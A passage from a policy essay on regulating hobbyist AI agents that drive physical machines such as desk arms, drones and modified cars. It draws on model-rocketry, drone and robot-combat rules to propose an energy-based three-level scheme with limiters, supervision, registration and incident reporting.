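| EU Machinery Regulation | Device | National authorities, and courts after an injury | Legal trouble, mainly after an injury | None yet: it applies from January 2027 |

Model rocketry has the best safety record and the most overlapping controls. A club flyer needs a tested motor, a rocket that passes inspection and a large enough field, so a single failure rarely hurts anyone.

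The evidence is poorest where the owner is the only enforcer, because nobody else is there to record whether a limiter worked. A rule with no outside observer will probably never have a good safety record, but that doesn't prove that the rule fails.

### Where the rocketry precedent fails

Firing a rocket motor uses it up, but people can copy model weights freely, so permits suited propellant better than they would suit software. This also affects recalls, because only a limited stock remains when an association withdraws a bad motor design, while people can keep copying and running a bad model for years after its withdrawal.

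Testing also means less for a model, because the result may not hold on a different machine or after retraining.

Agent frameworks spread just as freely. OpenClaw began as a weekend project in November 2025, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 81,000 forks as of 26 August 2026. Most are probably idle copies, but even the active ones would be too many for a volunteer committee to inspect.

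*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a licensing system that would make an AI agent a little more like a rocket motor. The people an agent affects pledge support or opposition, and the result decides whether it receives a licence for a limited amount of computing. The chip checks the licence offline, so the agent has to stop when the licence runs out. The design assumes that the deployer accepts the arrangement or a regulator imposes it. The paper excludes irreversible harm, which includes many injuries. A limit on computing also might not prevent a robot arm from hitting someone, because that takes very little computing.

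A better counterpart to the certified motor would be a small, factory-made limiter board that sits between any model and the machine's motors. An independent laboratory could test samples of it. The owner could still remove the board, but it would spare beginners the most dangerous part of the work, as the factory-made motor does.

The other difference is that a rocket launch happens at a known place and time, with an officer present, while a home robot may run all day with nobody in the room. In robot combat, hobbyists' armed machines fight in a cage, and an inspector can check a lot without reading any software. Under SparkFun's *AVC Combat Bots Rules and Errata*, a builder had to deactivate the robot in under 60 seconds, show that its weapon stopped when the transmitter was turned off, and fit a visible mechanical lock.

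These checks would work for an AI agent, since an owner can disconnect the model and see whether the motor stops. The penalties are harder to reproduce at home. NHRL, a robot-combat league, warns a builder who breaks its weapon-lock rule and, after a second violation, disqualifies the robot for the day.

### Who could play the associations' part?

Rocketeers and model flyers had associations before they had binding rules, so regulators had someone to consult. Agent builders have repositories and chat groups instead. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit behind the framework, has a plugin exchange, ClawHub. It directs users to an issue tracker for bugs, to Discord for setup questions and to a separate channel for security flaws, but it lists no channel for reporting that a robot hit someone.

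The OpenClaw Foundation is still the best candidate for the software side. It has full-time staff and runs councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment. A council on physical safety could require every motor-control plugin listed on ClawHub to have a limiter. People could still share a plugin without one elsewhere, but beginners would be less likely to find it.

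The foundation can't inspect a workbench or lend anyone a field, so somebody local has to do both. Model-flying clubs have the fields but may not want the newcomers. One drone pilot wrote on the Academy of Model Aeronautics blog that he kept his membership for the liability cover but no longer felt welcome among model-aeroplane flyers.

An association may also resist the regulator that depends on it. In December 2015, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) asked its members to hold off on federal drone registration after its executive council voted unanimously (McNabb, 2015, *AMA Tells Members Not to Register*). Such resistance can be healthy; a court, for example, agreed with the rocketry associations about propellant. But a regulator that gives an association special freedoms should attach conditions.

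Britain does this through its own version of the Article 16 system for model clubs. The Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) guidance, *GM2 Article 16 UAS Operations in the Framework of Model Aircraft Clubs*, requires an association to justify each departure from the ordinary rules in a safety case, show how it oversees its members, and describe any safety reporting scheme. The CAA's *Article 16 UAS operations in the framework of model aircraft clubs* adds that a club must, if necessary, tell the regulator about a member who has broken the conditions.

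The authorization can extend to temporary visitors, so a hobbyist could bring an agent-controlled drone to a club field for an afternoon if the club's procedures allowed it.

Lighter duties could give people a reason to join a club. The British Model Flying Association (BMFA) describes a proposal to lighten duties for active club members who fly low-risk models at declared club sites. However, the proposal excludes highly sophisticated model aircraft, and the regulator could easily put a drone with an AI agent in that group.

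### Proposals that scale duties to the danger

Several published frameworks match duties to what an AI system can do, but most are for offices. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve properties from 1 to 3, including human supervision and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. An average would hide that one serious danger, because eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 average only 1.17.

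That is a sound principle, but it works badly for classifying hobby machines. Long-term memory also scores 3, so an agent that remembers its owner's habits and switches on a lamp would share a tier with one that drives a car. The controls for that tier include validation by an outside party, which a company can buy but most hobbyists can't.

Singapore's voluntary framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), considers what an agent can do, how reversible its actions are and how autonomously it works. One of its case studies is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles the safest 60% alone, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't handle the remaining 10%.

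The question about realistic checking matters even more for machines, which can move several metres before a person reacts. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval in the system instead of the prompt, and testing the restrictions beforehand by attempting forbidden actions.

Ning and Ding give most weight to a robot's social role. A companion robot gets extra duties even if it scores low on everything else, while an industrial arm stays in the lowest tier under strict certification by its manufacturer. Weighting social role this heavily makes sense for emotional dependence, but it's a poor guide to which robots might physically injure someone.

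*Physical AI* is the closest fit for hobby agents. It proposes five illustrative tiers based on factors such as the severity of harm, people's exposure, tools and autonomy. The lowest tier covers supervised, low-energy sorting on a desk without sharp, hot or heavy tools, and the highest includes driving at traffic speed. A powerful industrial robot behind guards is in the second-lowest tier because the guards keep people away from it, and a hobbyist can apply the same principle by closing a door between people and the machine.

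### The case against

The usual objection is that even small burdens discourage beginners. When the US government introduced drone registration, the Small UAV Coalition, whose members included Amazon, Google and DJI, warned that a $5 fee might prevent people from registering, especially owners of toy-like drones (Fortune, 2015). Hundreds of thousands registered anyway, but nobody knows how many ignored the rule or chose another hobby.

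Enforcement is a more serious problem. In its 2021 rule on flights over people, the FAA wrote that its system is "largely based on, and dependent on, voluntary compliance". A reader commenting on the Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Advocacy Updates with UAS Registration* (2016) complained that registration reached club members who already behaved well, while his local hobby shop left buyers to register on their own. Rules for robot arms in spare rooms would be even harder to enforce.

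Rules may also drive people away from clubs. Mark Feist, a district officer of the AMA, writes that its paid membership has declined steadily since 2002 and blames online gaming, internet culture, the loss of hobby shops and "government overreach". The decline began more than a decade before drone registration, so drone rules can't have started it, though they may have made it worse.

Compulsory membership would be a poor answer. The FAA refused to require AMA membership for flights over people, calling it an unnecessary burden when other safety rules already applied.

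These objections are good reasons to keep the lowest level free, use measurements that people can make at home, and reward club membership without requiring it. They are much weaker reasons to have no rules for a car.

### A three-level scheme

The scheme below starts with the machine's energy and then considers who is nearby and who is watching. Level 3 is the maximum.

1. Work out the most kinetic energy the machine can have, counting a speed cap only if the agent can't change it. Up to 34 joules is level 1, up to 1,000 joules is level 2, and anything more is level 3. A drone of up to 250 grams starts at level 1.
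2. Add a level if people who haven't agreed to take part could come within reach.
3. Add a level if nobody is watching with a stop control that bypasses the model.
4. Ignore steps 2 and 3 if the machine always stays below one joule.

The 34-joule limit comes from the FAA's higher injury threshold for drones. That threshold refers to energy transferred to a person, so applying it to a machine's total kinetic energy is cautious. The 1,000-joule limit is a judgement. A 1,700-kilogram car exceeds it at about 4 km/h, while most hobby drones stay below it.

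The one-joule exception keeps the scheme from producing absurd results. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. Without the exception, it would be classed as level 3 if it cleaned unwatched while guests were in the house.

Light drones need their own rule because they can fall. A 250-gram drone dropped from 30 metres could hit the ground with 74 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. Boeing asked the FAA to add an energy limit to its 250-gram category, and another commenter suggested a speed limit. The FAA kept the weight test because a flyer can check a drone's weight with a scale, while an energy or speed limit would require proof that the drone complied.

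### The scheme on three home projects

The table sets out what the scheme would require. Some of these duties are already law in some countries, and others would be new.

| | Arm on a desk (level 1) | 250 g drone in a park (level 2) | Modified car on a public road (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiter | Speed, reach and force caps on a controller the agent can't reprogram | Height, distance and speed caps in the flight controller | Separate controller that caps steering, braking and acceleration, with published tests |
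| Supervision | A power switch within reach; the arm may run alone below one joule | One person watching the drone, with an override switch | A licensed driver watching the road, with monitoring the agent can't disable |
| Place | A clear table, with the arm clamped down | Open ground, away from crowds | A closed site first, then only the types of road that the tests cover |
| Registration | None | The operator's number on the drone | The device and its exact software version |
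| Insurance | Household cover that includes the arm | Liability cover that includes drones | A motor policy, after telling the insurer about the modification |
| Incident report | Any injury that needs treatment, or a fire | The same, plus damage above $500 or a failed override | Any injury, airbag deployment or failure to hand back control |

**The arm.** If the moving parts weigh one kilogram and the speed cap is 0.25 metres per second, the arm has about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, so it stays at level 1 even overnight. If the owner raises the cap to 1.5 metres per second, the energy reaches 1.1 joules and the arm loses the exception. It rises to level 2 when nobody is watching, and to level 3 if a child could also wander in. The owner can avoid the extra duties by restoring the lower cap, which the scheme should encourage.

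**The drone** starts at level 1 because of its weight and rises to level 2 because there are other people in the park. Registration is the most debatable duty here, because US law exempts recreational drones this light. The CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* says that on 1 January 2026 Britain lowered the weight above which flyers must take a theory test from 250 to 100 grams. Between those weights, a drone with a camera also needs a registered operator, according to the CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally*.

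The scheme follows Britain on registration because an agent usually needs a camera to navigate. FPV UK's *UK CAA Drone Rule Changes Explained* reports that, from 1 January 2028, Britain will also require Remote ID on privately built drones that weigh 100 grams or more and have a camera. Remote ID seems less urgent for a drone whose operator is standing in view.

**The car.** The agent may choose a route or request a lane change, but a tested driving system has to carry out either one. A general-purpose model that steers directly and takes seconds to decide should be used only in an empty car park. Few hobbyists could meet the testing requirement alone, though the users of a well-run openpilot fork could share the work. A private fork with no published tests should not be used on a public road.

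The scheme doesn't provide a way to detect that fork. Registration would mainly help after a crash, by showing investigators and the insurer what the owner had declared. *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that the ability to cause physical damage makes strong liability rules more important. That applies especially to the car, where one mistake could cost more than the owner will ever earn.

### What hobbyists should report

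Businesses that fly drones under Part 107 already have to report serious injuries and property damage above $500. The FAA issued 175 waivers for flights over people between 2016 and September 2020, and none of the holders reported such an injury or such damage. That is encouraging, but the FAA relied on the holders to report their own accidents and doesn't say how many flights they made.

A threshold based on harm would also exclude the robot dog that nearly ran into a table and the gripper that almost pulled its arm off the desk. Hobby agents therefore need a voluntary channel for near misses as well as compulsory reports of injuries. In aviation, NASA has long collected voluntary, confidential safety reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

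*Physical AI* recommends event records that link the model's identity to what the machine sensed, decided and did, its safety settings, and any human intervention. For a home project, a useful report could fit on one page. It should include the owner's request and the command log that a drone investigator would need. It should also give the exact versions of the model, framework and plugins, and say who was nearby and whether anyone tried to stop the machine.

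The limiter could save the command log automatically. It shouldn't upload video by default, because a home robot's camera also records guests who never agreed to it.

Injury reports should go to the regulator for that type of machine, while the OpenClaw Foundation could collect reports of near misses involving its framework. If ClawHub attached each report to a plugin version, its maintainers could notice the same fault in several homes and warn everyone who had installed it. ClawHub's download counts would give only a rough idea of how often a plugin runs, so the reports would be more useful for finding faults than for measuring risk.

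### Breaking the scheme with a blade and a crowd

Suppose the owner of the desk arm replaces its gripper with a kitchen knife. At 0.25 metres per second the arm still has about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, so it stays at level 1 and may run all night, which is plainly wrong.

A limit on blade speed wouldn't fix this. SparkFun caps spinning weapons at 20 feet per second when robots fight in the open air, and calculates the speed of the tip from the rotation rate and the diameter in inches:

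tip speed = revolutions per minute × diameter × 0.00436

The edge of a 4-inch disc reaches the speed cap at about 1,150 revolutions per minute. The knife moves at about 4% of the speed cap and can still cut.

At home, an exposed blade should move only inside an enclosure whose door cuts the power when it opens, and the same should apply to hot tools. Moving the arm to a higher level would be the wrong fix, since registering it doesn't make the knife any safer. NHRL also uses physical barriers. Its builders must fit a weapon lock whenever a robot has power outside the cage, and the league suggests pool noodles as covers for sharp blades.

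The scheme has a similar gap for heavy, slow machines. A 90-kilogram mower moving at half a metre per second has only about 11 joules of kinetic energy, which puts it at level 1, yet a mower of that weight pinned Hollister to the ground. The scheme therefore also needs a limit on how hard a machine can press. The technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people sets a limit of 140 newtons for the chest, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

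The scheme fails in a different way for the light drone. The drone would be at level 2 over both a packed festival and a nearly empty park, though an impact at the festival would be far more likely, if no more severe. If a person covers a quarter of a square metre seen from above, 20 people in a one-hectare park cover 0.05% of the ground. A crowd of two people per square metre covers half of it, so a drone that fails at a random moment is about 1,000 times as likely to hit someone. People in a crowd also can't easily get out of the way.

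The FAA ran into both problems with its own weight test. Its 2019 proposal would have let any drone of up to 250 grams fly over people under Part 107. Airline pilots' unions objected that exposed propellers could still injure someone, so the final rule made the ban on rotating parts that would cut skin apply to these light drones too. Flyers can comply by fitting guards they buy or make.

The FAA prohibited light drones from hovering, circling or flying back and forth over crowds unless they broadcast Remote ID. Remote ID helps police find the person flying the drone but doesn't prevent the drone from falling. An agent-controlled drone should stay away from crowds altogether. Its limiter can enforce a boundary, but a person has to draw it, because the flight controller has no data on where a festival is being held.

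Other machines will fail to fit the scheme in ways nobody has thought of yet. SPARC, which publishes a widely used rule set for robot combat, warns that "no amount of regulation" can cover every danger. It asks anyone whose design doesn't fit the categories to contact the event organiser before competing. The owner of an unusual home robot has no organiser to contact, but an association could offer someone to consult long before it was ready to inspect anything.
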